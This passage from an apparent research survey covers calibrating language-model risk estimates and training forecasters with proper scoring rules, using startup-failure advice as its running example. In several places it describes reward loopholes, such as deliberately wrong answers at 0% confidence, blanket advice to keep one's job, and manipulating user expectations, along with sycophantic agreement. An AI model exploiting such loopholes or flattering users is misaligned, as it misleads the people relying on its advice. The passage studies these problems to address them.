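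Given only the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.763, hardly better than assigning equal probabilities. It improved to about 0.64 with the articles, and GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 0.725 to about 0.61. News helps most with events that reporters follow closely, and they don't cover whether a particular founder will sign ten dentists. Official statistics might help the founder less than news helped these models, because a table of closure rates has no information specific to the founder's company.

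Xu and colleagues also describe systems in which a language model calls a specialized statistical model instead of making its own estimate. An assistant could use a cancer survival calculator this way, but it would repeat the calculator's errors, such as PREDICT's overestimates for older women.

### Recalibrating on past outcomes

A developer with records of earlier estimates and outcomes can correct the numbers without changing the model. Suppose an assistant told 500 founders that their chance of closing was 50%, and 350 of them (70%) closed. It told another 500 founders 90%, and 425 of them (85%) closed. The developer can now replace 50% with 70% and 90% with 85%. For other estimates, a common method is to fit a straight line in log-odds:

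corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

The two groups give a = 0.85 and b = 0.40. An assistant that estimates a 75% chance of closing for a new founder should therefore report about 78%. The correction raises low estimates and lowers the highest ones, which a simple warning about optimism could not do. It doesn't change how founders rank, so it can't help an assistant that fails to tell good plans from bad ones.

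Such a correction may not need much data. The hospital model in MedJev needed at most 200 patients with known outcomes. But a correction fitted to one kind of case can make estimates worse for another. In the earlier table of invented errors, an assistant put the risk of a complication from a routine operation at 25%, when the true risk was 5%. The founders' formula would raise that 25% to 60%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a more elaborate correction, a second model trained to read the first model's answer and estimate the chance that it was right. This cut the calibration error from 37 percentage points to 7 on questions like those used in training, but only from 46 points to 24 on six other sets of questions. An assistant that covers startups, operations and stocks would probably need a separate correction for each, and new ones whenever the developer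 changed the model.

### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

Training can change the estimates themselves, but many developers reward a model only for giving the right answer, which does not discourage overconfidence. Suppose a model is asked whether a company will close within ten years and how confident it is. It answers "yes", which is right for 80% of such companies. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.8 whether the model states 80% confidence or 99%.

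The method that Damani and colleagues propose, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from this reward. If the answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The model's average reward is now highest when it states q = p. With p = 0.8, the average is 0.64 for stating 80% confidence and 0.60 for stating 99%. The p² term also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right.

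If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has the same loophole even when right answers earn an extra point. It scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, has an expected total of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or −0.19. That is lower than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

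Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some necessary paragraphs from many questions so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. A version trained only for correct answers was right 63.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 37 points. The RLCR version was right nearly as often, 62.1% of the time, but its calibration error was 3 points.

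The reward reduced the error much more than the instructions did. Asking the ordinary version to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR version's error was only 9 points even when it was told to skip that analysis.

On six other sets of questions, the RLCR version's error was 21 points, compared with 46 for the ordinary version and 40 for the model before training. This is a large improvement, but an adviser who is off by 21 points could still mislead a founder badly. The method also trains on questions with known answers and rewards accurate confidence in those answers, which is different from accurately estimating whether somebody's plan will fail.

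### Training on real events

Turtel and colleagues used a proper scoring rule to train Qwen3-32B to forecast events whose outcomes weren't known when its evidence was published. They used news articles to generate 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, business and other subjects. Qwen3-32B received only articles from before a cutoff date. A separate model used later articles to record what had happened, and the logarithmic score of each forecast became the reward. Training needed no separate reward for correct answers, because the model gave only a probability for a fixed event and couldn't gain by choosing a different event.

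Training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written Metaculus questions, and cut its calibration error from 22 percentage points to 10. The original model had barely beaten the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large and scored 0.211. But the events were only days or weeks away, and the researchers used a model to write the training questions and decide their outcomes.

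In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, some of the same researchers compared five scoring rules on a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 others for testing, of which 28.5% resolved as "yes". Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The last row shows the constant answer for comparison.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
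|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 points | 0.72 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 4.3 points | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.7 points | 0.75 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 5.4 points | 0.74 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 4.5 points | 0.74 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 9.5 points | 0.74 |
| Always answering 28.5% | 0.204 | 0 points | 0.50 |

All five rules reward honest forecasts, so in theory they should lead to the same probabilities. In practice, Beta(8,8) reduced the calibration error much less than the others. The best Brier scores were 19% better than the constant answer's, while the original model's was 9% better. The AUC, which measures how well the forecasts rank cases, hardly rose, so most of the improvement came from more accurate probability levels.

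The researchers estimated that the version trained with the logarithmic score had the least unjustified variation in its forecasts. This matters to a founder, who usually reads only one answer. The comparison covers one model and one set of questions, and the researchers repeated the training for only two of the scoring rules, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

Training could also make the model give low probabilities on subjects where they aren't justified. Only 27% of the training events happened, and after training the model gave low probabilities more often. That is sensible for news questions. But if the model did the same with startups, it would understate the founder's risk when asked whether the company will close, and overstate it when asked whether the company will survive. A developer could reduce this problem by asking during training both whether each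 event will happen and whether it won't.

### Training a model to look for evidence

Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to find news articles itself, whereas Turtel and colleagues had supplied them to the model. Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched the news on several dates before each event was decided, gave a forecast each time, and received a reward based on the Brier score.

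On one set of later events, training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 0-to-2 scale, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.624. On another, training improved the score from 0.612 to 0.528, compared with Claude's 0.497. Forecasting each event on several dates worked better than using one date per event, especially more than two weeks ahead. The market's probabilities were still more accurate than the trained model's.

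Ye and colleagues then tested finding evidence separately from turning it into a probability. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the original. Using articles chosen by the trained model instead of the original improved a given model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Learning to report better probabilities therefore contributed much more than learning to search. This suggests that giving an assistant access to statistics will not be enough to improve its advice if it misjudges what they mean for the user.

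Their results also show how an ordinary technical choice can undo a proper scoring rule. In a common training method, the model answers each question several times, and training favors the answers with above-average rewards. Many developers also divide each reward's difference from the average by the spread of the rewards. Suppose several forecasts for the founder are close to the true closure rate of 80%. Their Brier scores are about four times as spread out if the company survives as if it closes. Dividing by the spread therefore gives survival a quarter of its proper weight, and by Ye and colleagues' formula, training pulls the forecasts toward 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. When they included this step, the model's probabilities became too extreme, although it picked the most likely outcome about as often as without it.

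### Training on failures

If missing failures make models too optimistic, the obvious remedy is to add failures to the training data. Chemists have discussed this problem for years, because journals and patents mostly describe reactions that worked. *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences* (2021) argues that a model trained without failed reactions tends to predict that any mixture of chemicals will react. A more recent review, *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, warns that the usual methods of estimating uncertainty can't identify predictions made unreliable by missing examples.

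Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, tested whether learning from failed reactions improves a specialized model that predicts reaction products. The model had already been trained on reactions in US patents. For one type of reaction, the researchers had 22 successes and 748 failures. Ordinary training on the successes left the model's accuracy at 54.9%. Reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to distinguish successes from failures, raised it to 58.6%. With 220 successes, ordinary training did better, reaching 68.5% compared with 63.2% for reinforcement learning.

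Failures therefore helped when successes were scarce, but more successes helped more. The failures also had to be informative. Toniato and colleagues explain that a model learns little from chemicals paired with random, unrelated products, whereas a reaction that gave a plausible but unexpected product shows where the model's predictions go wrong. The equivalent for startups would be a company that looked promising but later closed, described as it appeared before it closed.

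These accuracy figures cover only reactions that worked. They measure how often the model named the right product, not whether it could estimate the chance that a reaction would fail. About 97% of the smaller training set was failed reactions, because the researchers removed most of the successes. A model that used that figure as the true failure rate would greatly overestimate how often reactions fail.

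Similarly, accounts of failed companies could teach an assistant which plans tend to fail, but the failure rate it learned might depend on how many accounts the developer added. Developers could avoid this by using complete cohorts of companies, with successes and failures in their true proportions, or by supplying the base rate separately. Lee's proposed experiment with failed clinical trials would need the same precaution.

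### Discouraging flattery without discouraging users

A developer could also reduce the reward for telling users what they want to hear. In the earlier calculation, a reward of k for encouragement lowered the stated failure rate by k/2. A penalty of the same size would cancel this effect. But the developer might overestimate k and set the penalty twice as high. If the true failure rate were 80% and the reward alone had lowered the stated rate to 70%, this penalty would raise the stated rate to 90%.

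Agreement is easier to detect than undue optimism, but penalizing it could backfire. An assistant trained to disagree would become less hopeful with a confident founder and more hopeful with a gloomy one, whatever their real chances. A better reward would compare two versions of the same question, as Atwell and colleagues did when they attributed an opinion either to the user or to a stranger. The assistant would lose points if its estimate moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the stranger's. It could still avoid this penalty by telling everybody that the risk is 30%, so training would also have to reward accuracy.

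There is little evidence on how well such rewards work. In their experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a judge that favored the opposite of values such as supportiveness, but this barely reduced a small model's inappropriate agreement.

Overcorrection can lead people to turn down good options. In the earlier example, a founder with $1 million to gain, $100,000 to lose and a 20% chance of success had a good bet. An assistant that put the chance at 5% would make it look like a bad one. Similarly, a patient might refuse a fairly safe operation because an assistant exaggerated the risk.

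Some models may already underestimate opportunities. Cho and Koshiyama describe Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way because its low estimates of success account for most of its negative Skew, but their situations are invented, so they can't confirm that the estimates are too low.

Overcorrection is also harder to notice than false hope. A founder who quits a job on bad advice may complain when the company closes, but someone who keeps the job on bad advice never finds out that the company would have worked.

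### Whether better forecasts lead to better advice

Forecasting skills carry over to some extent. After training on generated questions, Turtel and colleagues' model improved on questions written by people, and AlphaBet improved on a second benchmark. In both cases, the model still had to give probabilities in a fixed format. None of the studies described here trained a model on numerical forecasts and then checked whether its ordinary advice matched real failure rates more closely.

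This training may improve advice somewhat, because a model that has learned to estimate closure rates accurately could use those estimates when a founder asks whether to quit. But the training rewards only the final number, so the model could learn to be careful when asked for a probability and stay just as encouraging otherwise.

The closest evidence is Cho and Koshiyama's small test of recommendations. They conclude that a bias in one kind of question doesn't carry over uniformly to another, but the test is weak support for this because its scores don't reliably measure optimism or caution.

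Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to the form of real advice in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained Qwen3-8B to read a patient's symptoms and list three possible diagnoses, each with its own confidence, and included the Brier score of each confidence in the reward. The model found 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient, compared with 0.65 for a model trained to give a single answer and run three times. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The method could help a founder choose between several plans, though the replies are still lists of labels and numbers.

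Researchers could test the transfer by sending real users' questions to a model before and after forecast training, without asking for a number. Readers would estimate the failure rate that each reply implies. If the implied rates moved closer to the actual ones, the advice would have improved. A third copy of the model, trained for the same time on unrelated questions, would show whether forecast training was responsible.

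### Rewarding advice by its outcomes

A more ambitious approach would train the assistant on the advice itself. The assistant would answer the founder in ordinary language, and a reader who saw only the reply would estimate the chance that the company closes within five years. Once the outcome was known, the reader's estimate would be graded with a Brier score, and the assistant would earn more reward for a more accurate estimate. Vague praise would earn little because it wouldn't help the reader estimate the risk. Parts of this idea have been tried. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier project by Band and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to calibrate longer pieces of writing.

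However, a single outcome contains very little information. Suppose the true chance of closing is 55%. One reply leads readers to estimate 40%, and a more accurate one leads them to estimate 60%. The better reply improves the expected Brier score by only 0.02, but on any one company the two scores differ by 0.2, and either reply can come out ahead. The developer would need about 400 companies to clearly distinguish the better reply's advantage from chance.

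Those outcomes would also take five years to arrive. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's forecasts, adds rewards once the outcomes are known, and then trains the model on them. Three open-weight models improved over successive rounds. This works for events that are decided soon, but a developer will probably have replaced an assistant long before its advice to founders can be scored. As in testing, the developer could instead use older companies or closure within a year. However, the model may remember what happened to the older companies, and a one-year outcome could favor plans that survive briefly and then fail.

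*RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by simulating the outcome. A real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for example by buying a product, and another model simulates whether the product meets the user's needs. The user or an AI evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the simulated result. *RLHS* argues that ratings given immediately after a conversation can reward a chatbot for manipulating what users expect, and that later ratings should reduce this problem. For advice about startups, the simulation would need an accurate failure rate. If only 30% of simulated companies closed when the real rate was higher, the assistant would learn the same mistake. The developer could prevent this by setting the simulated failure rate from official records.

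Asking users what happened would reintroduce survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 founders take an assistant's advice and 500 of their companies close. If 60% of the founders whose companies survive report back, but only 20% of the others do, the developer will hear from 300 founders whose companies survived and 100 whose companies closed. The failure rate would appear to be 25% instead of 50%, and training on these reports would make the assistant too optimistic. Matching users to business registers would avoid this, but it would require their consent.

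When someone decides not to start a company, there is no outcome to measure. If the reward only penalized failures among the assistant's users, the assistant could avoid the penalty by telling everyone to keep their job. Scoring the accuracy of its forecasts removes that incentive, but its advice would still affect which companies exist to be scored. Xu and colleagues list this feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an unsolved problem.

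Users' preferences may be the hardest obstacle. If an assistant correctly tells founders that they have a 20% chance of success and that the bet is still worth taking, about four in five of them will fail. Many of those founders may later rate the advice badly, and those who succeed may wish it had been more encouraging. A developer can reward this advice by scoring the forecast instead of the user's satisfaction, but may lose customers to a company whose assistant tells them what they hope to hear.
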